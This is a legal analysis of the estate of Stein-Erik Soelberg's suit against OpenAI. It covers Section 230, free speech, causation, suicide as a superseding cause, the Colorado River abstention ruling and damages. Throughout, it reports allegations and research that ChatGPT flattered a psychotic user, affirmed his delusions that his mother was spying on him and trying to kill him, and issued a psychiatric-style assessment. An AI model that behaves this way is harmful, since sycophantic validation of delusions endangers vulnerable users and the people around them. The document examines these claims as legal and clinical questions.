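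ChatGPT's replies do not closely resemble either case. Osbourne recorded his songs for the public years earlier, while ChatGPT wrote to Soelberg alone, in response to what he had just told it about himself. This made it more like a private adviser, and a human therapist who carelessly told a psychotic patient he was sane could not expect the First Amendment to block a malpractice suit. But the radio station urged listeners to do something dangerous right away, whereas nothing in the public chats shows ChatGPT urging Soelberg to hurt anyone. OpenAI could therefore argue that the estate wants to punish it for agreeing with an opinion.

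### Whether Section 230 covers text the model wrote

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user libels someone on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook. Judge Kuhl described this protection in her *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) as immunity from liability for "speaking or publishing third-party content".

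Section 230 immunity would be difficult for OpenAI to claim because its own model wrote the replies. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses its immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful.

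OpenAI could argue that GPT-4o learned from other people's writing and that Soelberg supplied the delusions himself. The argument has some force for passages in which ChatGPT merely repeated his words, and Section 230 might well cover a newspaper article that the chatbot displayed unaltered. It has very little force for the "Delusion Risk Score", because Soelberg asked for an evaluation but did not write the score, and no website had published a medical report about him. Human authors also learn from other people's books but are still considered to have written their own.

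Even companies that host other people's content have recently had trouble using Section 230 as a defence. In November 2025, Judge Kuhl refused to let it keep the social media cases from a jury (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) describes a tentative ruling against TikTok in February 2026, in a suit over features that allegedly keep children scrolling. If Section 230 does not bar a claim about the design of a video feed, it should be less likely to bar a claim about text the company generated.

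OpenAI has used the Section 230 defence only occasionally. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the company cited Section 230 in its answer to the Raine family. In an earlier defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters, OpenAI instead argued that the person who prompted ChatGPT knew its statements were false and that its terms warned of errors, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion against Garcia. No public report shows OpenAI raising the defence against Soelberg's estate.

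### The rulings of 2026

No reported ruling in a ChatGPT or Gemini injury case had settled any of these questions by early December 2026. A California answer is most likely to come from the group of state suits that Judge Stephen Murphy ordered on 3 February to be heard together, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review counts twelve suits in the group, including the Raine and Adams cases. A trial judge's ruling there would not bind Seeborg, but a published decision by a state appeals court would carry considerable weight with him.

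Judges have issued narrower orders in the meantime. On 13 April, the day Seeborg let the Lyons case continue, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco state court ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a hearing in May. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the man's former girlfriend says the chatbot fuelled his delusions about her. The order is temporary and doesn't regulate the content of the chatbot's replies.

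In the most recent notable ruling, a Delaware judge refused in July to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal (2026). She left the suit's new legal questions for later, including his allegation that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, which he says he learned from the chatbot. Free speech arguments were still in dispute in the Gemini case in June and in the Florida State University case in October.

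Congress could settle the product question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, after Soelberg's death, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. OpenAI could cite the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover chatbots, although courts give unpassed bills little weight.

### How the six alleged defects fare

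Section 230 is a weak defence to all six defects, because each concerns OpenAI's own software or text. The product and free speech questions divide them more sharply:

| Alleged defect | Does it look like product design? | Free speech difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard to end dangerous conversations | Yes, it is like a missing cut-off switch | Fairly low |
| Features that encourage dependency | Yes, if the estate names specific ones, such as memory | Low |
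| Human-like manner | Probably, since *Garcia* treated human mannerisms as design | Moderate, because style is part of expression |
| Failure to recognise psychosis | Probably, if the defect is a missing detector | Depends on what ChatGPT must do next |
| Sycophantic replies | Arguably, as a tendency that comes from training | Moderate |
| Accepting and elaborating false premises | Least clearly | High |

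Limits on memory are the easiest change to defend as a design change, because OpenAI could stop carrying a user's suspicions from one chat into the next without taking a position on whether they are true. An automatic cut-off is slightly harder to defend this way, because when it triggers depends on the content of the conversation.

Sycophancy could help the estate answer a free speech defense. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett wondered whether the First Amendment applies differently to an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, a description that nearly fits a sycophantic chatbot. OpenAI would also have trouble presenting flattery as a message it chose to convey, because its published rules forbade it. The company could still rely on its users' right to read the replies.

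The hardest case is a requirement that ChatGPT challenge false premises, because a court would need some idea of which beliefs are false, and some of Soelberg's beliefs were religious. A jury that punished OpenAI for telling a man that he served "a divine directive" would be close to judging a religious opinion. The estate would have a safer argument in the rule that ChatGPT should not issue psychiatric assessments, because that rule applies equally to every belief.

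To show jurors that ChatGPT was dangerous, the estate's lawyers will want to read out its most disturbing replies. But the more they dwell on the words, the more the case looks like a dispute about content. They will need to present each reply as evidence of a feature OpenAI could have changed, such as the lack of any block to stop ChatGPT from assessing a user's sanity.

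## Whether ChatGPT caused the deaths

To win on a claim of dangerous design or careless launch, the estate must show that the design or launch led to Soelberg's death. Lyons makes the connection in one sentence of the complaint, which Courthouse News quotes: "This murder-suicide would not have occurred but for Mr. Soelberg's 'relationship' with ChatGPT." A jury would have to decide whether he would have died anyway and, if not, whether ChatGPT contributed enough to count in law and whether his own decision to kill himself relieved OpenAI of responsibility. For the estate, these questions all concern the suicide, and his mother's killing matters to its claims mainly because it may have led to his death.

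### But-for cause and the substantial factor test

California jurors decide causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would think it contributed. The contribution must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Judges usually add a but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

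Courts make an exception when two independent causes were each enough to cause the harm, as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. This exception fits Soelberg's case poorly. If ChatGPT harmed him, it did so by worsening an illness he already had, so the two causes were not independent.

Lyons only has to show that ChatGPT more likely than not played a role. Her sentence refers to Soelberg's whole "relationship" with ChatGPT, but the legal test is narrower: what would have happened if OpenAI had designed the chatbot properly or given the warning it owed. In that scenario, Soelberg would still have had ChatGPT in 2025, and he would still have been drinking and believed he had a connection to the divine, but ChatGPT would have replied differently. When he asked about his mother's printer, it would have suggested ordinary reasons for the blinking, and when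 he asked for a clinical evaluation, it would have declined to give one.

Whether ChatGPT caused the deaths therefore depends on which defect the estate proves. If the defect was that ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg for months, a safer version would have given him many sceptical replies, and it is reasonable to think these would have made some difference. If the only defect was that ChatGPT did not cut off dangerous conversations, fixing it might have changed nothing, because his public chats contain no threat that would obviously have triggered a cut-off.

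### Illness and drinking since 2018

OpenAI could argue that Soelberg's earlier problems explain the deaths, because he had been drinking heavily and threatening or attempting suicide since late 2018, four years before ChatGPT existed. The company's lawyers argued similarly in the Raine case. They wrote that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death, and they pointed to earlier risk factors, Bloomberg Law reported.

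A past suicide attempt is one of the strongest predictors of suicide, but most people who survive an attempt do not later kill themselves. Soelberg lived for about six years after his 2019 attempt, through unemployment, surgery and further trouble with the police. Lyons can ask the jury what changed in 2025. OpenAI can reply that police arrested him again in February, that he was screaming in public in March, and that his mother wanted him to leave the house, which gave a sick man a grievance against her unrelated to ChatGPT.

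Alcohol complicates both accounts. Heavy drinking can cause paranoia and makes people more likely to act on impulse. A toxicology report would help show whether Soelberg had been drinking when he died, and his medical records might show whether his worst paranoid periods coincided with his heaviest drinking.

The estate responds with an old rule that a defendant takes the victim as it finds him. If someone carelessly knocks down a man with an unusually thin skull, he must pay for the fractured skull, even though most people would only have been bruised. Under that rule, OpenAI could not escape liability by showing that a healthy user would have dismissed the "Delusion Risk Score".

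But the rule applies only if the defendant's conduct caused the harm. It would not help the estate if Soelberg's illness would have killed him that August whatever ChatGPT wrote. Nor does it make OpenAI pay for the illness itself, because California's standard jury instructions let a plaintiff recover only for the worsening of an existing condition. It is hard to separate a death into existing and added harm, so jurors who thought ChatGPT had led an already suicidal man to kill himself could still hold OpenAI liable for his death.

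### Starting a psychosis and deepening one

The estate's lawyers wrote in the complaint that ChatGPT "created and expanded on a delusional world", but in their Hagens Berman press release they said that its design had "intensified" a mental health crisis. The second claim is easier to defend because Soelberg was already describing a divine connection in December 2024.

The estate needs to show only that ChatGPT worsened Soelberg's existing delusions, provided that the deaths would not have happened without that worsening. Similarly, a company that gives a drinker the means to drink himself to death cannot defend itself by arguing that he already drank.

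Comparing Soelberg's case with that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who is suing OpenAI over a crisis in May 2025, shows the difference. In the amended complaint published by Tech Justice Law Project, Brooks's lawyers say he ran a recruiting business and had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails, recipes and film criticism without harm. Brooks has to show that the chatbot brought on an illness in someone who had none. But a jury can clearly compare his condition before and after the crisis, which Soelberg's history does not allow.

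The delusions Soelberg expressed publicly also grew markedly from May 2025, a month after OpenAI expanded the memory feature so that ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past chats. The timing fits the estate's theory that memory made his delusions worse, but two men are far too few to establish a pattern, and both came to public attention because something had gone wrong.

Clinical research, mostly reports of individual cases, supports the idea that chatbots can worsen delusions. In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. In her chat logs, the doctors could see the chatbot encouraging the idea and telling her that she was not crazy. She recovered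 on antipsychotic medication, stopped taking it, and relapsed about three months later.

That is more than anyone outside OpenAI is known to have for Soelberg, and it still did not establish what caused the woman's psychosis. She had depression, took a prescribed stimulant and had gone without sleep, and both stimulants and sleep loss can bring on psychosis. The chatbot may have supplied the content of her psychosis without causing it. An expert witness would face the same difficulty with Soelberg, where the substance involved was alcohol rather than a stimulant.

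Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had raised the hypothesis in 2023, later studied the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark with colleagues. They found 38 patients, fewer than one in a thousand, whose use of chatbots appeared to have had harmful consequences, most commonly worsening delusions. The true number is probably higher, since staff had no routine reason to ask about chatbots. But a note that a patient's delusions grew while he was using ChatGPT cannot establish that ChatGPT made them worse. People who are becoming psychotic often withdraw from others, and may talk to a chatbot more for that reason.

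Researchers at King's College London collected 17 cases from press and online reports in 2025. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, told The Wall Street Journal that he had treated 12 patients within a year whose mental health emergencies involved AI. Neither collection has a comparison group. The chat log study of 19 people who reported harm also lacks one, because people who talked to a chatbot for months and stayed well had no reason to volunteer. The experiments in which researchers sent scripted delusions to GPT-4o measured only the model's replies, which no patient read.

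A study from the digital health publisher JMIR examined 29 Quebec decisions involving people whose delusions were about AI. It has almost no bearing on the case, because someone can believe that an AI system is controlling his thoughts without ever having used a chatbot, much as earlier patients believed that radio transmitters were controlling theirs.

These gaps could keep the estate's experts from testifying. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges have had to exclude expert testimony that does not rest on reliable methods. Lyons will need an expert to say that chatbots can worsen psychosis and that ChatGPT worsened Soelberg's. Judges are often wary of case reports as proof of the first claim. But in *Wendell v. GlaxoSmithKline* (2017), the Ninth Circuit let experts link two drugs to a young man's rare lymphoma even though no large study had shown the connection. It did so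 partly because the disease was too rare for such a study.

OpenAI can answer that psychosis is common and that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so researchers could do a large study. Lyons can reply that the most informative experiment, giving people with psychosis a chatbot that agrees with their delusions and seeing whether they get worse, would be unethical. The mechanism she proposes is also familiar, since psychiatrists have long taken care not to endorse a patient's delusions. Her experts would have more trouble accounting for Soelberg's drinking, isolation and earlier suicide attempts and explaining why ChatGPT still mattered.

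### When a suicide breaks the chain

Even if the jury decides that Soelberg would have lived had ChatGPT been safer, OpenAI could still argue that his suicide was a superseding cause, an act so independent that the company is not legally responsible for his death.

The leading California decision on causation in suicide cases is *Tate v. Canonica*, which an appeal court decided unanimously in 1960. Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had threatened and accused him in front of friends and business associates until he became disturbed and killed himself. The defendants argued that suicide always breaks the chain of causation. Justice Duniway, who wrote the opinion, traced this idea to the English law that treated suicide as a felony and confiscated the dead person's goods. California had never made suicide a crime, so he felt free to adopt a different rule.

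Under that rule, a careless defendant is not liable if the person understood what suicide was and had the power to refrain. The defendant may be liable if its carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse, even if the person knew what he was doing. The test is whether "he could, in spite of his mental illness, have decided against suicide".

Duniway made liability easier to prove against defendants who mean to cause serious suffering. They are liable if the suffering was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the victim chose to die. Hagens Berman's accusation that OpenAI "knowingly" bypassed safety measures would not meet this test, because *Tate* excludes deliberate acts done without intent to injure, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted to make Soelberg suffer.

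A later case shows how generously jurors may read "uncontrollable". Jerry LeFlore, a roofer, slipped on wet roofing material, fell more than 30 feet and was left paraplegic. About 17 months later he took a fatal overdose of barbiturates. A psychiatrist testified that he had made a "conscious choice" to die. The jury nevertheless held the general contractor liable for his death, assigning it 75% of the responsibility, his employer 25% and LeFlore none. In *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co*, Elkington (1978) found enough evidence of an uncontrollable impulse in the testimony about LeFlore's depression, sleeplessness and the effects of paralysis on his life. He also held that a plaintiff need not prove insanity, only a "mental condition" that led to such an impulse.

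*Grant* would help the estate a good deal, because under it Soelberg does not have to have been raving or unable to recognise a knife. But the psychiatrist in that case knew of no mental trouble before the fall, and nobody could dispute the physical injuries. The estate's experts would have to attribute Soelberg's state of mind in August 2025 to an injury that no scan would show, and he had tried to kill himself years before.

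*Tate* left open whether a defendant might be liable for a freely chosen suicide if it was foreseeable. A California appeal court addressed foreseeability in *Green v. Healthcare Services* (2021), which Horvitz & Levy's *Rehabilitation center that could reasonably foresee its patient's suicide may not assert* (2026) summarises. Jeffrey Green, a patient at a drug treatment centre in Anaheim, wrote that he would be suicidal if he left. A psychologist assessed him, decided he was not suicidal and put him under observation. Green jumped from the roof soon afterwards. The court upheld a verdict for his mother, reasoning that the jury could not have found the centre negligent without finding the suicide foreseeable, and that a foreseeable suicide cannot be a superseding cause.

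If Judge Seeborg followed that reasoning, the estate could avoid arguing about impulses. But the treatment centre had taken charge of Green and had his note. Duniway had already observed that courts treat hospitals differently because a hospital's duty may be to stop a patient from harming himself. OpenAI will argue that it had no such duty to Soelberg and that *Tate*'s stricter rule applies.

The reasoning in *Green* also applies less well to the strict liability claims, since a jury can find a design defective without deciding what the company should have foreseen. A defendant that loses the superseding cause argument may not have to pay all the damages, as the jury in *Green* still assigned 35% of the fault to the man who died.

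Connecticut law might be more favorable to the estate. *Edwards v. Tardif* (1997) concerned a doctor who prescribed antidepressants to a woman who then took a fatal overdose. The state's Supreme Court held that a suicide does not break the chain of causation if it was a foreseeable result of the defendant's negligence. If Seeborg chose Connecticut law for these claims, Lyons would have to prove that OpenAI could foresee suicide among delusional users, but not that Soelberg was unable to stop himself.

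### Two routes to the suicide

The estate's claims require considering the two deaths separately, because Soelberg's suicide could have come about in more than one way. The sentence about the "murder-suicide" treats them as a single event.

Soelberg's delusions may have led directly to his suicide. The bank suing on behalf of Suzanne Adams alleges that he stabbed himself hoping to rejoin the chatbot in the "afterlife", according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*. The Wall Street Journal's reporting gives this some support. In one of his last known chats, it reported, Soelberg told ChatGPT they would be together in another life, and ChatGPT answered, "With you to the last breath and beyond." If the bank is right, he might have killed himself even if his mother had been away that week. The passages Lyons's lawyers have published do not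 repeat the bank's allegation.

Alternatively, the delusions led Soelberg to kill his mother, and the killing led him to kill himself. According to The Answer San Diego, Lyons alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg his mother was spying on him and had already tried to kill him. The bank adds that ChatGPT listed more than ten attempts on his life and praised him for surviving them. If he believed this, he could have thought he was defending himself. He might then have killed himself because he was horrified by what he had done, feared prison, or stopped believing the delusion when he saw her body.

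Each route has a weakness where the other is strong. On the direct route, the but-for question is hard for the estate, because Soelberg had attempted suicide before he ever used ChatGPT. The superseding cause question is easier, since a suicide that grew out of a delusion looks much more like an uncontrollable impulse. (It would not be one automatically. Someone who expects to meet a friend in the next life can plan his death quite calmly.)

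But-for causation is easier to show if the argument is that ChatGPT led Soelberg to kill his mother and that the killing led to his suicide. People had told the police that Soelberg had threatened others, but no public information suggests that he had ever tried to kill anyone, and ChatGPT had repeatedly confirmed his reasons for fearing his mother. The link between the killing and the suicide is harder to establish legally. Duniway quoted the legal scholar William Prosser on the person who is in command of his faculties but whose life "has become unendurable to him", and whose choice to die therefore supersedes the defendant's liability. Soelberg could fit that description if he realized after the killing that he had no reason to fear his mother.

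Lyons can answer that any remorse Soelberg felt was part of the harm. Psychosis does not end instantly, and he may have been no saner when he stabbed himself than when he attacked his mother. The time between the deaths would matter, but the medical examiner's public findings do not establish it. A few minutes would suggest a single psychotic episode, while several hours would give OpenAI room to argue that he was no longer psychotic when he killed himself.

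Federal procedure allows Lyons to plead both routes and choose between them later, based on the evidence. She has good reason to do so, because the published parts of her complaint explain at length why Soelberg might have feared his mother but say very little about why he would want to die. They also don't describe the suicide as something he could not control. The first version of the Tate family's negligence claim failed because it lacked that allegation, though the court gave the family a chance to add it.

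### What the chat logs could show

The public evidence is incomplete and comes from Soelberg himself. Collins and colleagues reported that his YouTube profile held several hours of recordings, and the Journal's larger count included what he had posted elsewhere. Lawyers for both estates quote from the chats. Because Soelberg chose what to post, these excerpts are better evidence of what he believed than of how ChatGPT usually behaved.

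In December 2025, the bank complained that OpenAI had refused to give it the complete logs. No public report shows that either estate has obtained them since. Lyons can demand them once the two sides exchange evidence, and she may also be able to recover part of the chat history from Soelberg's phone or computer.

Even chats that Soelberg deleted may survive. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI had to keep saving new logs until late September. If Soelberg used an ordinary consumer account, the order therefore covered the months in which his delusions grew fastest and the days before he died.

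Unlike the videos, the dates and times on the messages could show whether Soelberg or ChatGPT first suggested that his mother was dangerous, and how soon he accepted the idea. They could also show how long he spent in conversation and whether he wrote through the night, which matters because sleep loss can worsen psychosis. If ChatGPT sometimes challenged him, an expert could check how he responded. If he calmed down after a sceptical reply, that would be strong evidence for the estate's but-for argument, whereas if he argued, closed the chat and started again elsewhere, that would be evidence for OpenAI.

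Lyons should have little trouble getting the logs before a jury. The rule against hearsay keeps out many statements made outside court, but only when a party uses them to prove that their contents are true. Lyons wants to use the logs to show that Soelberg read that the printer was a surveillance device, and how he reacted, not to prove that it was one. Courts would normally admit his own messages as evidence of his state of mind.

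Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the bank, has said he expects the logs to document how chatbots turn users against the people around them. The logs could also weaken both estates' cases. If Soelberg stopped using ChatGPT in late July, or spent his last days asking it about unrelated matters such as car repairs, the link between the chats and the deaths would depend on an expert's opinion about how long a delusion lasts.

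The logs may also help establish when the deaths occurred. Daily Journal follows the complaints in dating them to 5 August, but Courthouse News, in its report on the bank's suit, dates them to 3 August and says police found the bodies two days later. If the earlier date is right, Soelberg was already dead when OpenAI admitted on 4 August that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion. The time of his last message would be the earliest he could have died. If he wrote to ChatGPT after killing his mother, those messages would be the best available evidence of whether he still believed she had been trying to kill him.

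## Whether the son's case duplicates the mother's

The two estates want the same chat logs and quote some of the same conversations. In March 2026, OpenAI used that overlap to argue that the federal court should defer to the Adams case, which was already pending in state court. Judge Seeborg refused because he doubted that a decision about Suzanne Adams's death would settle whether ChatGPT caused her son's death.

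### The Adams case

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 11 December 2025, 18 days before Lyons filed her suit. Edelson PC, which also represents Adam Raine's parents, represents the bank. The bank makes the same seven kinds of claim as Lyons and sues everyone she later sued, plus Microsoft. Collins and colleagues reported that the bank accuses Microsoft of approving GPT-4o's release while knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety testing short.

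The bank's complaint alleges that Soelberg's chats with ChatGPT endangered his mother, Adams. It says ChatGPT "put a target on the back" of Adams, Courthouse News reports. Soelberg believed that Adams and one of her friends had pumped psychedelics into his car's ventilation to poison him, and the bank says ChatGPT treated this as part of a coordinated assassination attempt. The bank is asking for a jury trial and punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff.

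One judge cannot easily hear both cases. A defendant can often move a case between citizens of different states from state court to federal court, but generally not if the defendant is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so the bank's case will almost certainly stay in state court.

The estates also have conflicting interests. Soelberg killed Adams, so her estate could in principle have sued his. In the bank's case, OpenAI can tell the jury that Soelberg alone was to blame, and no one in the courtroom will be responsible for defending him.

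### The coordinated state cases

California lets one judge manage similar lawsuits from different counties in a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, or JCCP. In November 2025 the plaintiffs in seven ChatGPT suits, including Allan Brooks and Zane Shamblin's parents, asked to have their cases and the Raines' coordinated this way. They argued that all eight cases concerned the same version of the same product, that OpenAI would raise the same defences in each, and that the evidence would run to terabytes. The court received notice on 2 January 2026 that the bank's suit might be added.

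Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), he listed 12 cases, including the bank's. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) had counted 13 the day before. The extra case may be a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which Murphy left out because he had not received confirmation of proper notice.

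OpenAI supported coordination, while the bank and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, opposed it. Murphy did not record their reasons. Edelson probably did not want its two cases to move at the pace of ten others, and the bank's case fits the group less well because the person who died was not the user. Coordination gives OpenAI one judge, one main round of document requests and fewer conflicting rulings on questions such as whether ChatGPT is a product. But the plaintiffs keep their separate lawsuits, and each must still prove what ChatGPT did to a particular person.

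Murphy also stayed (paused) all 12 cases until a trial judge took charge of the group. During the stay, no party could challenge a complaint or ask the court to force the other side to hand over evidence, although the parties had to keep negotiating over incomplete answers to earlier requests. The bank therefore could not compel OpenAI to produce Soelberg's chat log during that time.

The Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, then approved the arrangement. Mealey's reported on 12 March, in *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026), that the first batch contained ten cases. It is unclear which two of Murphy's twelve cases were left for later, but by mid-April the Daily Journal was describing the Adams case as part of the group.

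### The Colorado River doctrine

A federal court normally has to hear a case that it has the power to hear, even if a state court is dealing with the same events. The main exception for duplicate lawsuits comes from *Colorado River Water Conservation District v. United States* (1976). The US government had sued about 1,000 water users in a federal court in Denver over rights to rivers in southwestern Colorado, where the state had its own system for dividing up the water. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the federal suit, but said federal courts have a "virtually unflagging" duty to hear the cases before them, which only exceptional circumstances could excuse.

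There is an unusually good reason for one court to decide all the claims in a water rights dispute. In a dry year, the amount one farmer may take depends on what everyone else may take, so two courts cannot divide the same river in different ways. Conflicting verdicts about ChatGPT would be undesirable, but OpenAI could obey both by paying one estate and not the other.

In the Ninth Circuit, judges applying the doctrine weigh eight factors. They ask whether either court already controls disputed property, whether the federal courthouse is inconvenient, whether two cases would lead to piecemeal litigation, which case is further along, and whether state or federal law applies. They also ask whether the state court can protect the rights of the parties in the federal case, whether anyone is seeking a friendlier court, and whether the state case will resolve everything in the federal one. The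 last factor can be decisive by itself, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (1993) that a federal judge may not stay a case if there is substantial doubt that the state proceedings will resolve it.

### OpenAI's motion and the estate's reply

In its motion of 10 March, OpenAI argued that the Lyons case threatened to waste court resources and produce piecemeal litigation, Mealey's reported. The Answer San Diego reported that OpenAI also accused the other side of forum shopping and of using two court systems to recover twice for the same events. The estate replied about two weeks later that its suit was not parallel to the bank's, according to Law360.

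OpenAI was right that the cases overlap heavily. Both depend on how GPT-4o worked, what the company knew about it, and what the model wrote to one man over several months. The same engineers may have to testify twice, and one jury could find GPT-4o defective while the other finds it safe.

The accusation of forum shopping was weaker. Courts usually worry about a plaintiff who sues in state court, does badly there and tries again in federal court, but Lyons is not a plaintiff in the Adams case and had no defeat to escape. OpenAI could argue that the same relatives may benefit from both suits. That may matter when a court calculates damages, but it is a poor reason to stop one estate from suing.

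The timing also weakened OpenAI's motion. Murphy had stayed the state cases five weeks before OpenAI filed it, and Mealey's did not report the Judicial Council's approval until two days after the filing. OpenAI was therefore probably asking the federal judge to wait for a case that was itself on hold.

### Seeborg's order

Seeborg denied the motion on 13 April. He acknowledged that the two suits shared defendants, legal claims and important facts, but found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one.

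His main reason was that ChatGPT might pose different dangers to its users and to the people around them. Courthouse News quotes him as writing that the question of how "GPT-o4" (evidently GPT-4o) caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with the question about Soelberg's suicide. He applied this reasoning to both the design and warning claims.

Suppose that by June 2025 OpenAI had received several reports of delusional users harming themselves but none of users attacking their relatives. A jury could then find that OpenAI should have warned people about suicide but had no reason to warn them about violence towards others. Lyons would win her warning claims and the bank would lose its own, even though both deaths followed from the same conversations.

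Daily Journal reports that Seeborg found that none of the doctrine's factors supported OpenAI. He noted that duplicative proceedings are common. He also rejected the idea that a state court was better placed to hear the claims.

Seeborg also criticised OpenAI's lawyers, writing that the defendants "repeatedly misstate the law". They had suggested that federal courts must defer to parallel state proceedings, but the doctrine merely allows them to do so, and only in exceptional cases. He refused to defer because he concluded that the state case was not the kind of parallel suit the doctrine requires, as Mealey's explained in *Colorado River Doesn’t Require Abstention In OpenAI Murder-Suicide Case* (2026).

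The result looks correct even if the two dangers are less distinct than Seeborg suggested. If the bank lost, Lyons could still sue, because a judgment normally binds only the parties and those whose interests they represented. OpenAI might argue that the bank had in effect represented the same family, but this would be difficult because the two estates disagree about how much blame Soelberg deserves. If the bank settled, the state court would not decide anything about ChatGPT.

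A win for the bank would help Lyons but would not settle her case. In *Bernhard v. Bank of America* (1942), Justice Traynor held that someone who was not part of an earlier lawsuit may sometimes hold the losing side to the court's findings. If a state jury found GPT-4o defective, Lyons could therefore argue, once any appeals were over, that OpenAI must accept that finding. She could also remind the federal judge that OpenAI had called the two cases duplicates. But she would still have to prove that the defect caused Soelberg's suicide and show what his estate and heirs lost.

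Lyons won for the estate by arguing that her case was distinct from one about the killing. If she later argues that ChatGPT led Soelberg to kill his mother and that the killing led him to suicide, she will rely on much of the same evidence as the bank. Federal judges can bar a party that won on one position from later adopting a contradictory one. Lyons's arguments probably don't contradict each other, since a killing can be one step on the way to a suicide, but OpenAI will be able to quote her earlier filing against her.

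### What the order left open

Hagens Berman's case page lists the suit's status as "Motion to Dismiss Denied". That is literally true, because OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss or stay the case, but it may mislead readers because people usually take the phrase to mean that a judge has tested the claims. Seeborg decided only that the federal court should hear the case.

He did not decide whether California or Connecticut law applies, whether OpenAI owed Soelberg a duty of care, whether ChatGPT is a product, whether the First Amendment protects its replies, or whether the suicide broke the chain of causation. When he described GPT-4o as possibly encouraging delusions and self-harm, he was stating a question for trial, not finding that it did so.

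OpenAI can still challenge the claims themselves. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a defendant may argue in its answer, in a later motion for judgment or at trial that the complaint fails to state a valid claim. OpenAI can also ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a jury to resolve.

OpenAI would find it much harder to appeal the April order right away. In *Gulfstream Aerospace v. Mayacamas* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a party generally cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to stay or dismiss a case under *Colorado River*. A plaintiff can usually appeal a stay immediately, because it may in practice end the federal suit.

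### Where the two cases stand

The coordinated state group has grown since February. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, an undated announcement that was online by August 2026, counts 19 lawsuits. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* confirms that San Francisco Superior Court will handle them, and Murphy's order sends any appeals to the First Appellate District. In October, Tech Justice Law filed three more suits against OpenAI in the same court, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The families were still suing OpenAI in San Francisco on 1 December, when KQED, the local public broadcaster, published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. No public report describes a ruling on the merits of the bank's claims, a trial date or a settlement.

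There is no public report of any of these in the Lyons case either. The April order at least gave the estate a second way to get the evidence, since Lyons can ask a federal judge to make OpenAI hand over Soelberg's chats without waiting for the state group. If she gets them first, the bank's lawyers will probably want copies.

It is also unclear which federal judge now has the case. In November 2026 Hagens Berman's page listed William H. Orrick, another judge of the same court, although it credited Seeborg with the April order. The case number on that order ended in "RS", Seeborg's initials, and Law360 still named him in June. The court may have transferred the case to Orrick after that, or Orrick may have been the first judge assigned, in which case the firm never updated the page. No public source explains the discrepancy, but the court's docket would show which judge has the case.

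If Orrick has the case, he will probably let the April ruling stand, as judges usually do with a colleague's earlier decisions in the same suit. But he would be free to decide the questions Seeborg left open, including to what extent the estate must separately prove that OpenAI knew its users might harm themselves.

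## What the estate can recover, and whether the killing bars it

Lyons is seeking survival damages, economic losses and punitive damages from OpenAI, according to Hagens Berman. The Daily Journal reports that the suit also seeks extra safety measures for ChatGPT. Neither source gives a dollar figure. How much a jury could award depends on what Soelberg and his children lost, how much of the blame falls on him and which state's law applies. OpenAI may also argue that no court should award his estate anything for the consequences of a killing he committed.

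### What the children and the estate could claim

In California, a wrongful death claim belongs to the closest surviving relatives, though the administrator may bring it on their behalf. Soelberg was divorced and had two children, so any award would probably go to the children. They could recover the financial support he would have given them, the cost of his funeral, and compensation for the loss of his affection, company and guidance. They could not recover for their grief or for anything he suffered himself.

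The financial part of the damages may be small, because Soelberg had been out of work since 2021 and was living with his mother. Lyons could argue that a man with a business degree and a career at Netscape and Yahoo might have recovered and gone back to work, but OpenAI would point to seven years of drinking and arrests. The value of his companionship depends on how close he was to his children, and very little about that is public.

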